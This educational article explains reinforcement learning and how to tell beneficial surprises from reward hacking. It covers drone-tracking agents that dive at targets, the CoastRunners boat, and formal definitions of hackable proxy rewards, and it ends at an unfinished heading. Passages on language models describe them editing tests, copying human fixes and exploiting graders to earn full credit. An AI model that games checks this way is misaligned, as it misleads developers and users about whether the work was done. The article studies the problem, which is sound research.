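# Telling Beneficial Surprises from Exploits in Reinforcement Learning

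## How agents learn from reward and why they surprise their designers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score higher, without being shown the right action. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat champions at Go and poker, to control plasma in fusion reactors and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

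Because the program works out its own way to score well, it often finds strategies that nobody planned. A *beneficial surprise* is an unforeseen strategy that achieves the intended outcome, often better than known methods do, as when a drone keeps its target in view with a manoeuvre its operators had not expected. The *intended outcome* is what the designers want from the task, including limits they never wrote down. An *exploit* is a strategy that earns a high score without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Beneficial surprises and exploits look alike on a chart of training scores because of how the training works.

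### The learning loop

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*, such as a board game, a simulated robot's surroundings, or a folder of computer code. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the position of the pieces, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a complete game. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights based on the rewards, and the agent runs more episodes with the updated policy.

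The adjustments aim at a higher *return*, the total reward that the agent collects over an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form, in which later rewards count for less. Chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices, so the algorithm works on the average, or expected, return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

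Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.99^17 = 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route has the higher discounted reward.

Discounting also determines how far ahead consequences matter. By Murphy's rule of thumb, the horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For an agent that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of roughly two seconds, so damage that appears a minute later has practically no effect on the return. A designer can therefore leave delayed consequences out of the task just by setting γ, without changing the reward.

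### Why the reward is a stand-in

Ideally the reward would be high exactly when the agent achieves the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives two reasons why designers usually reward something else. One is that agents reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. For example, winning the dungeon game NetHack means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but a learning agent almost never achieves one, so its reward would be zero in nearly every episode. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which also goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending a level.

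The other reason is that some goals are hard to measure. No formula captures a suitably polite tone of conversation or a tidy house. A home-cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could earn that reward by putting everything where it belongs, or by pushing things under the tables and into the wrong cupboards. The reward that designers use in place of the outcome they want is called the *proxy reward*.

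One kind of proxy comes with a partial guarantee. Designers who face a rare goal often add bonuses for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. A careless bonus changes what the best policy is: if the agent can enter a rewarded state, leave it and enter it again, it can collect the bonus indefinitely. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, as Murphy relates, that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and pays the agent

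$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from s to s′. The agent gains when it reaches a more promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves, so going round in circles earns nothing extra, and the total differs from the original return only by a constant. The proof protects the original reward from the bonuses. It does nothing for an original reward that was already a poor stand-in.

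### Simulators and missing rules

Training takes a great many episodes, and early in training the agent acts more or less at random. This would be slow, costly and dangerous on a real robot, so designers use a simulator, a program that computes what the robot's actions would do. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time.

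No simulator is exact, and the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes the main approximations. Contact between objects is a major one. Real materials deform and friction varies with speed, but simulators typically reduce contact to points, springs and simplified friction to save computing time. Few simulators model the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so real motors deliver less torque than simulated ones. Simulators also mostly leave out wear and heat, which change a real machine over its life. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform superbly in simulation just by exploiting these inaccuracies, and on hardware the same policy can endanger the robot and the people near it.

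They also separate two quantities that are easy to run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy, and is the difference between its expected return in the two places:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap, because a strategy that doesn't rely on the simulator's faults loses little when they disappear. A crude simulator therefore doesn't prove that a surprising result is false. But both terms in the formula use the same reward, so a strategy that exploits the reward itself may transfer to hardware with no drop in score. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this problem the "objective gap" and lists it separately from bad physics. In its example, a robot inserts a part to the right depth and passes the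 simulator's success test, but the part would not hold in a real fixture.

Simulators leave out more than physics. People who play a game or do a job respect many constraints through common sense, and designers tend not to write these down. As Dharna and colleagues put it, the environment enforces only what designers anticipated and chose to enforce. The agent has no other source of rules. An *unstated limit* is a constraint that people in the field take for granted and that the designers left out of both the reward and the environment. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) therefore count the choice of environment as part of the task specification, alongside the reward. They suggest that most wrong assumptions about the environment involve details the designer never thought of.

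### One search, two kinds of result

In many methods the algorithm updates the policy by means of a quantity called the advantage. For an action a in a situation s it is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where Q is the return to expect after taking that action, and V is the return to expect from the policy's ordinary behaviour in that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less. Rewards are the only evidence of success that goes into Q and V. If two strategies yield the same return, one by a brilliant manoeuvre and the other by a bug in the simulator, the calculation treats them identically, and no label for either comes out at the end.

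The agent must also try actions that do not yet look good, or it would never find better ones. One simple method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. When one of these actions leads to reward, the algorithm makes that action more likely, and later trials build on it. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo, describes such training as millions of "micro discoveries" piled on top of each other. He was talking about creativity in Go, but the description fits an agent that homes in on a loophole just as well. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits.

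According to Krakovna and colleagues, whether an agent's ingenuity produces a beneficial surprise or an exploit depends on the specification. An ingenious solution is welcome when the reward and the environment capture the designers' intent, but when they do not, the agent applies the same ingenuity to exploiting the difference. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle on something close to what the designers intended, while a strong algorithm finds the loophole. An unchanged specification that caused no trouble with one learner can therefore fail with a better one.

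Whether a loophole counts as a success also depends on the purpose of the exercise. Krakovna and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is a good sign when researchers are testing whether a new algorithm can maximise a score, since the agent has found a novel way to do what the objective literally specified. The same behaviour is a failure when someone needs the agent to complete the intended task.

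An agent can exploit its reward without intending to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a test environment for studying reward hacking in language models, states that a loophole and enough optimisation pressure are sufficient, even in a model that otherwise behaves well. Looking for bad intent is therefore a poor way to find exploits, and its absence is only weak evidence that a strategy is legitimate.

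### Language models that learn from code and mathematics

The same loop now trains language models. The model is the policy, each action adds a small piece of text, and an episode is one answer or one stretch of programming work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical reward. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, and a rule compares it with the known result. For competition programming, a compiler runs the model's code against prepared test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, covers the format of the response. The developers chose not to use a neural network to grade these tasks because they had seen models exploit such graders during large-scale training.

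A fixed rule is harder to fool than a neural network, but it is still a proxy. Comparing final answers cannot separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe how incomplete tests and small defects in the surrounding software let models earn full credit without solving the task. They also find that hardening the tests before training does not catch every weakness, because some surface only as the policy improves. This is what one would expect if stronger learners find loopholes that weaker ones miss.

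In programming tasks, even thorough tests cannot show whether a model solved the problem in the intended way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that the usual reward depends only on the final state of the code, not on how the model reached it. A model may edit the tests, or it may find and copy the fix that a human programmer once submitted for the same fault. Copying the fix does remove the fault, so whether it is an exploit depends on the intended outcome. It is an exploit if a developer wanted the model to learn debugging, but not if a user only wanted working software.

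### The judge's two errors

Someone has to judge whether a surprisingly high score comes from a discovery or an exploit, and they can be wrong in either direction. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them."

Accepting an exploit means relying on a policy that does not do its job, and further training will usually entrench it. The harm may also spread beyond the original task, since *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites findings that models which learn reward hacking in programming tasks go on to misbehave more broadly. Rejecting a discovery is harder to notice, because the designers "fix" the environment or add a penalty, the agent returns to methods that people already knew, and the records show no failure.

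How sure the judge needs to be depends on what each error would cost. Let p be the probability that the behaviour is an exploit, C_E the cost of accepting an exploit and C_D the cost of rejecting a discovery. If the judge must decide at once, accepting is the better choice when

$$p<\frac{C_D}{C_E+C_D}$$

If accepting an exploit would be nine times as bad as losing a discovery, the judge should accept a behaviour only when the chance that it is an exploit is below 10 percent. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. The judge can therefore be right to accept a behaviour in a computer game but refuse the same behaviour, on the same evidence, in a machine that works near people.

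Making tests stricter, on its own, only replaces the error of accepting exploits with the error of rejecting valid solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability* looked for programming tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch (a proposed change to the code), and had language models write additional tests to close the holes. Of those new tests, 61.9% failed on the known correct patch, so adding them unchecked would have turned right answers into failures. A language model that judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits did little better. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be settled by running the code, 30 were wrong. Lu and colleagues require a repair to block the exploit and still let valid solutions through.

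To reduce both errors at once, the judge needs information that the proxy reward did not provide. In a few fields, an *exact check* fully determines whether the agent succeeded, such as the rules of Go for a game or a computer check for a formal proof. In other fields, the judge relies on an *independent measure* of success, one that the agent was not trained on and that does not share the proxy reward's flaws.

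## A drone-tracking project that produced both kinds of surprise

Engineers at Texas A&M University have worked for more than a decade on small drones that keep a ground target in view without a human pilot. In one test flight, their agent kept a target in view with a manoeuvre its operator had not expected. In later simulations, funded by Sandia National Laboratories, agents with more control over the aircraft dived at the target, and this behaviour was not apparent from the training scores.

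### A camera that cannot turn

A military surveillance drone often needs a crew of four: one person to fly the aircraft, one to point the camera, and two to command the mission and gather intelligence (Valasek, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016, *Intelligent Motion Video Guidance for Unmanned Air System Ground Target Surveillance*). Larger drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a mount that turns independently of the aircraft. Many small fixed-wing drones cannot carry a gimbal, so the camera is fixed to the airframe and the only way to point it is to steer the aircraft. In the Texas A&M simulations, the camera points sideways and 20 degrees down. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle to watch a stationary target for long.

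In Valasek and colleagues' simulation, the aircraft flew at constant altitude and speed, and the agent controlled only the bank angle (the sideways tilt of the wings). At each step, it could change the angle by two degrees in either direction or leave it alone. The agent observed the target's position in the image and the current bank angle. Its reward was +20 when the target reached the centre of the image, −5 when the target touched the edge, −20 when the target left the frame, and zero otherwise.

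The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each available action in each situation and favors the action with the highest estimate. The university's Vehicle Systems & Control Laboratory (VSCL) first demonstrated the algorithm in flight in December 2017 and later tested it on stationary and randomly moving targets.

### The target that moved unexpectedly

The beneficial surprise came in a test flight that Valasek, Lehman and Goecks reported in 2019. They had trained the policy in simulation and let it keep improving in flight. During the flight, the target behaved unexpectedly. A human operator would have circled in the opposite direction and tried to find the target again later. According to Lehman, Hackett and Valasek (2022), in *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, the agent instead gradually increased its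 distance from the target and tracked it without a break. They write that a pilot would not have thought of this.

Geometry suggests why the manoeuvre works. A target moving across the line of sight at speed v and distance R shifts in the camera's view at a rate of about v/R. At 5 metres per second and 100 metres away, that is nearly 3 degrees per second. At 200 metres the rate is half that, so the aircraft has twice as long to turn before the target reaches the edge of the frame.

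This surprise was easy to judge because the task was to keep the target in view, and the camera showed that it stayed there. But this was one incident in one flight, and the reward included no penalty for distance, even though a target farther away occupies fewer pixels. An agent that kept moving away from a vehicle could hold it in the frame long after an analyst could no longer identify it.

### Diving at the target

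The early agent could not change its altitude or speed, and the laboratory wanted one that could. In *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks (2020) trained a neural-network policy to control the elevator, throttle, engine nozzles and ailerons of a simulated Harrier, a jet that can hover. After 23,000 training episodes, the policy kept the target in the frame for a full minute, the maximum length of a simulation run.

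When Lehman and colleagues continued this work, their agents repeatedly dived at the target, which the earlier flight-test agent had never done. The researchers suspected that the larger set of controls, and perhaps the aircraft model, caused the dives. The journal version of the study, Lehman and Valasek's *Design, Selection, Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Single Agents for Ground Target Tracking* (2023), reports that going from four state and action variables to 15 allowed the agent to exploit reward functions that the project had used before.

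The usual training charts did not show the dives. Researchers typically follow two curves, the average reward and the average episode length, and both were stable. An episode in this simulator ended when the target left the frame or the aircraft broke a safety limit. A policy that dives in much the same way every time therefore produces episodes of similar length, and its curve looks like that of a policy that has settled down. The dive was visible in the step-by-step altitude record of an individual flight. Lehman and colleagues concluded that they had to change the environment until its evaluation figures reflected whether the behaviour was desirable. They also wanted long, robust tracking and flight records without dives.

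They use the term "emergent behavior" for both the dive and the useful retreat in the test flight. For comparison, they cite AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, famous for the program's unexpected Move 37, and OpenAI's account of an agent that scored points in a boat race without finishing the course. They judge the harmful kind to be more common.

### How the reward could favour a dive

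The new agents earned reward only for keeping the target near the centre of the image. Goecks gives the formula:

$$r=\left(1-\frac{\sqrt{X_T^2+Y_T^2}}{\sqrt{X_{\max}^2+Y_{\max}^2}}\right)^2$$

X_T and Y_T are the target's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre, in pixels. X_max and Y_max are the largest values they can take before the target leaves the frame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for Autonomous Tracking of Evasive Ground Target* (Van Wijk, Eves and Valasek, 2023), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives these as half the camera's resolution. The simulated camera has 1024 by 768 pixels, so they are 512 and 384, and the distance from the centre to a corner is √(512² + 384²) = 640 pixels.

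A target exactly in the centre therefore earns 1 per step, and a target in the corner earns 0. At 64 pixels from the centre the reward is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and at 320 pixels it is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Squaring makes the same improvement worth more near the centre. Bringing the target from 64 pixels to the exact centre adds 0.19 per step, while bringing it from 384 pixels to 320 adds 0.09.

Altitude does not appear in the formula. Nor does a crash, which costs the agent only the reward it would have earned by flying on, and discounting can make that loss very small. Suppose an agent has two options (the figures are invented for illustration). It can dive for 400 steps with the target 64 pixels off centre and then crash, or circle for 1,350 steps with the target 320 pixels off centre. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are

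$$\text{dive: } 0.81\times\frac{1-0.99^{400}}{1-0.99}\approx 80 \qquad \text{orbit: } 0.25\times\frac{1-0.99^{1350}}{1-0.99}\approx 25$$

At γ = 0.99, the dive's return is three times the orbit's. Lengthening the orbit would not make it better than the dive, because even an endless orbit would return only 25. Without discounting, the orbit's return is slightly higher, at 0.25 × 1,350 = 338 compared with 0.81 × 400 = 324 for the dive.

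| Discount factor | 400-step dive at 0.81 | 1,350-step orbit at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 25 |
| 0.995 | 140 | 50 |
| none | 324 | 338 |

The middle row uses the discount factor from Goecks's experiments. In this example, γ would have to be about 0.9991 for even an endless orbit to match the dive.

The frequency of the agent's commands matters too. Lehman and colleagues at first had the agent issue 100 commands a second. At that rate, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of about one second, and the agent counts a reward four seconds away at less than 2 percent of its value. The calculation shows how this reward could favor a dive, but it does not establish that discounting caused the dives in the simulations. The agent also needed controls that let it dive, which the bank-angle agent did not have.

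### The repairs

Lehman and colleagues first replaced the hovering Harrier with a model of a Cessna 172 in forward flight, to give the agent a better chance of flying smoothly. The agent improved but still spiralled down to the target. The Cessna model also lacked the coupling between an aircraft's pitching and its rolling and turning, which the agent needed to experience in training. The team later switched to the RMRC Anaconda, a small drone that the laboratory flies, and built a model of it from flight data.

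The team next added an altitude penalty. The agent could move up and down freely within a band around the ideal altitude, but outside the band it lost reward in proportion to the deviation. The team used a band because they did not want to forbid altitude changes altogether, which the flight-test agent's designers had done. Dives and spirals became far less common, but episodes were still too short. Many agents now started towards the target and pulled out before they hit it, but they had not learned to circle it.

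Average return went up after the team added the penalty, even though the image reward was unchanged. A penalty can only lower a flight's score, so the new flights must have earned more from the image than the old ones. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to better tracking during the episode. If they are right, diving did not earn the most total reward even under the original reward function, and the agent had settled on it before finding a better strategy. However, the returns varied widely, and diving might still have earned the higher discounted return.

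Because of that variation, the team looked for a more stable learning algorithm. They compared DDPG, TD3, TRPO and Soft Actor-Critic, training each from three random starting points. Agents with similar scores could behave differently. Episodes lasted about 400 steps with every algorithm, yet some TD3 agents cut the engine's thrust immediately while some TRPO agents went straight to full thrust. The DDPG agents moved the controls rapidly back and forth, a fault called ringing. The team kept Soft Actor-Critic because it learned fastest at the start, ended up the most stable and had the least ringing.

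The comparison also revealed a fault in the reward. The team wanted longer tracking, but a higher reward did not mean longer tracking, since average reward differed significantly between the algorithms while episode length stayed the same. The team tried many other reward structures, which roughly doubled the average episode length, but the agent still did not learn to orbit.

The team then put a conventional flight controller between the agent and the aircraft. The agent no longer moved the elevator or rudder itself. It asked for a forward speed, a pitch rate, a sideslip angle and a bank angle, and the controller worked out how to achieve them. The controller relies on a linear model of the aircraft, in which x stands for the aircraft's speeds and angles and u for its control settings. For any request it calculates the steady state x\* and the control settings u\* that would hold the requested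 values, and then applies

$$u=u^*-K(x-x^*)$$

so that any departure from the steady state produces a correction. The matrix K sets the strength of the corrections, and the team chose it to keep both the deviations and the control movements small. With the controller in place, episodes went from about 400 steps to around 1,350.

The largest gain came from giving the agent fewer decisions to make. The team let it command only the bank angle and left the rest to the controller. The diving stopped and the agent began to turn, though it did not complete a full circle. The team then cut the command rate from 100 a second to two. A turn takes several seconds to bring the target back towards the centre, so the agent had to choose correctly hundreds of times in a row before the reward arrived at the old rate, but only a handful of times at the new one. The slower rate also lengthens the agent's horizon,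 from about one second to about 50 if γ is 0.99.

With both changes, average episodes became 49 times as long, and the agent no longer hit the ground. It could also follow a randomly moving target, although the team had trained it on stationary ones. Two commands a second performed well compared with 10, 5 and 0.5. Van Wijk and colleagues later found that faster command rates also made tracking worse on a simulated multirotor, a drone with several rotors that can hover. They too say this is because the agent has to get more actions right in sequence.

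Lehman and colleagues made all of these repairs in simulation and left flight tests for later. Because they made several changes on top of one another, the 49-fold figure reflects their combined effect. It cannot show how much the altitude penalty or the new algorithm would have achieved alone.

### What the repairs took away

The project had set out to give the agent more than one control, but the most successful repair left it with only the bank angle. This kept the agent from diving, but also from climbing for a wider view, slowing down behind a target that has stopped, or speeding up to catch one that is escaping. The repair therefore removed any useful strategy of that kind along with the harmful one, and a chart of episode lengths does not show that loss.

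Narrow control does not rule out discoveries. The agent that backed away from its target in the test flight found something its operator had not considered, even though its altitude and speed were restricted. The altitude band also restricted the agent less than the single command did. It penalized large departures but left the agent free to vary its height within the band, where it could still find an unforeseen manoeuvre.

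Lehman and Valasek are more optimistic in the journal version. They report that Soft Actor-Critic can produce workable tracking without limits on the agent's states and actions, provided that designers set up the environment properly. Much depends on that condition, because their remedies include a simpler set of actions and a different command rate as well as a better reward.

Work on multirotors gives some support to letting an agent keep more freedom. Van Wijk and colleagues let their agent command altitude, forward and sideways speed, and rate of turn. Their reward favours the centre of the image even more strongly than the original one. On a 1024 by 768 frame, it would give 40 for a target 64 pixels to the side of the centre and 10 for one at 320 pixels. But it also subtracts 40 when the target nears the edge and 80 when the agent loses sight of it. The agent tracked targets for more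 than 12 minutes, keeping them on average 23 to 27 pixels from the centre. A multirotor can hover, so a preference for the centre can be harmless in one but dangerous in a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to choose between a well-centred target and a long flight.

However, diving continued to appear in the laboratory's work. In December 2025 Payton Clem defended a master's thesis there on a multirotor that tracks hostile targets in wind while using the sun for concealment. VSCL's *Machine Learning* lists diving and ringing among the behaviours the thesis set out to reduce, and reports that a redesigned reward reduced them effectively.

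### An interceptor that catches with both sides of its net

A more recent drone project also produced both kinds of surprise. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a pursuing drone with a rigid circular net against an evading drone that was learning at the same time. The pursuer earned 10 points for a catch and lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena, with small penalties for distance from the target, collisions and violent commands. A catch counted when the evader's centre came close enough to the net.

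The pursuer learned to turn its net towards the evader, which made the catching surface as large as possible. The reward had no term for this. The pursuer also learned to catch with both sides of the net, so it didn't have to turn round to catch an evader that had slipped behind it. These tactics serve the purpose of the task, provided that a real net works from both sides. If a real net held a drone only from the front, catching with the back would exploit the simulator's rule for what counts as a catch.

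The evader could find a less welcome strategy of flying close to the walls, where it was safe because the pursuer lost reward for leaving the arena. Gavin and colleagues wanted agile flight in the open, so they added a zone along each wall where only the evader lost reward. As with the altitude band, the change discouraged one strategy and left the rest of the space free. They also gave neither drone a reward when its opponent crashed, so that the agents would learn to pursue and evade rather than to force crashes.

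The learned pursuer did well in the contest it had trained for. Over 10,000 simulated episodes in a small arena, it caught the learned evader 78.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a standard method that flies straight at the target. In a large arena, the figures were 66.5% and 24.6%. But when the target in the large arena hovered, the learned pursuer caught it in only 20.7% of episodes, while the standard method caught it every time. Gavin and colleagues think the pursuer rarely encountered a stationary target in training because its opponent was always trying to escape. The pursuer also received no record of past positions that would have shown a target was staying still.

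They then flew the policy on a real drone in an indoor arena, with no further training. The drone flew for 28 seconds without crashing and made seven catches. The evader was simulated on a ground computer, so the test showed that a real drone could fly the learned manoeuvres, but no physical object entered the net from either side.

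## Deciding in advance what would count as an exploit

The interceptor drone catches targets with the back of its net. Whether this counts as a discovery or an exploit depends on what its designers mean by a catch. If they decide that only after seeing the scores, they can convince themselves of either answer.

Researchers have proposed several criteria for telling exploits from beneficial surprises. The criteria mostly give the same answer in obvious cases, but they require the judge to know different things, and they miss different exploits. A boat race from 2016 is a good test of all of them.

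### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a computer game about boat racing. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems race.

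The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably would not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule can be harmless on one course and useless on another, so a judge has to examine the rule and the course together.

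### The letter and the intention

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The boat fits this definition because it collected points as specified but never finished. A robot arm in another of their examples also fits. Its designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

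This criterion requires someone to state the intended outcome separately from the reward. Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit also depends on why someone trained the agent. By Krakovna and colleagues' reasoning, circling the lagoon for points would be a good sign in a pure test of score maximisation, but OpenAI's benchmark was supposed to measure racing, so the high score was misleading.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. "Did not intend" is ambiguous. If it means only that nobody foresaw the action, every beneficial surprise becomes an exploit. The definition separates the two only if the phrase means that the action goes against what people wanted, and the paper does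 use the word "undesired" elsewhere.

### Rewards that can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when pursuing a proxy could make the real result worse. They compare the proxy with a *true reward*, a reward function that captures what the designers actually want. Each policy π in a given set then has a true return and a proxy return. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

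$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

In that case, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. A pair that ties on either return does not count.

Take three ways of playing CoastRunners, with invented figures:

| Policy | True return | Game score | Bonus for finishing |
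|---|---|---|---|
| Win the race | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| Finish last | 2 | 90 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The game score and the true return are hackable, because circling gets a higher score than winning but a lower true return. The bonus for finishing is cruder than the true return, since it gives the winner and the last boat the same reward, but it is unhackable on this set of policies because it never puts two of them in the wrong order.

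Another boat picks its strategy at random before each race, winning five times in six and circling the rest of the time. Its expected true return is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, and its expected bonus is 0.83. The boat that always finishes last has a true return of 2 and a bonus of 1. Adding the random boat's policy makes the bonus hackable, because that policy has a higher true return but a lower bonus than always finishing last.

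The same construction works in general. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither is constant. A policy that is best under both can be mixed in any proportion with one that is worst under both. Any third policy will match one of these mixtures on true return and one on proxy return. If those are different mixtures, any mixture between them has a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. In the example, finishing last matches winning two-thirds of the time on true return and winning every time on the bonus, and winning five-sixths of the time lies between the two. Two non-constant rewards can therefore avoid every such disagreement only if they rank all policies identically.

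Policies that choose afresh at every step cannot mix in this way, because mixing requires remembering the choice made at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for these policies differently. To calculate a policy's return, multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted, and add up the results. Both returns are therefore linear functions of these visit counts. Stochastic policies, which choose actions with some probability, together fill a region with volume in the space of visit counts. If two linear functions never rank two points in such a region in opposite orders, they must rank all its points identically, unless one function is constant. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets have volume too.

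Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie before they swap places, and a reward that produces the tie can serve as the proxy. This works because a finite set has gaps between its policies. When every mixture is also in the set, some mixture has already swapped places by the time the pair ties.

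A neural network that outputs probabilities can represent an infinite set of policies. A judge who compares a finite set of saved policies may find that the proxy and an independent measure rank them in the same order. That is evidence about those policies, but further training can produce a policy outside the set.

Small omissions from a reward can be safe, but they aren't always. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable across the eight possible combinations of rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

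Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular strategy is an exploit. Nearly every practical proxy is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur. They also consider their definition arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements between the rewards that training is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Designers can still use the definition before training by looking for two strategies that the reward ranks in the wrong order. For CoastRunners, anyone could have found such a pair by comparing a full race with a few minutes spent beside targets that reappear.

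### Worse than a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that would apply to rewards people actually use. It had to exclude rewards that were never sensible stand-ins for the true reward, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also needed a threshold, because a mediocre result is not necessarily caused by hacking.

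They get both from a reference policy, which they call the base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy does worse than the reference policy on true return:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

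In one of their tests, a few autonomous cars influence traffic in which most drivers are human. The true reward is the negative of the total commuting time of all vehicles, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The agent that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps stopped.

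Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other tasks. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political downsides of some restrictions. In the glucose simulator, it prioritizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. The language-model task uses a small learned reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants appear watered from there. The table gives true reward, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

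| Task | Reference policy | Optimised for the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

For CoastRunners, human players are the natural reference. They pick up targets as they race, so among them score and progress probably go together, as OpenAI had assumed. The trained boat scored higher than they did but never finished the race, so by that comparison it was hacking. But if the reference is a beginner who never finishes either, the boat is no worse and doesn't count as hacking under this definition. A judge who chooses the reference after training can therefore choose one that gives the verdict they want.

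The threshold also misses partial exploits. A boat that circled for ten minutes and then finished ahead of most human players would pass, although much of its score came from the lagoon. An agent that learned badly, meanwhile, can fall below the reference without exploiting anything. The interceptor drone in the previous section caught a hovering target far less often than the standard method, but missing the target also lowered its reward. A judge should therefore require a high proxy return as well as a poor outcome before calling a behavior an exploit.

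Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a different reference, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. Performance below that level is detrimental, while performance above it can be beneficial even if it is far from the best possible. This reference is suitable for deciding whether to deploy an agent, but too lenient for judging whether the agent does its job. The circling boat would not count as detrimental, because it achieves as much in the race as a boat that stays at the start.

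### A score that rises while the work gets worse

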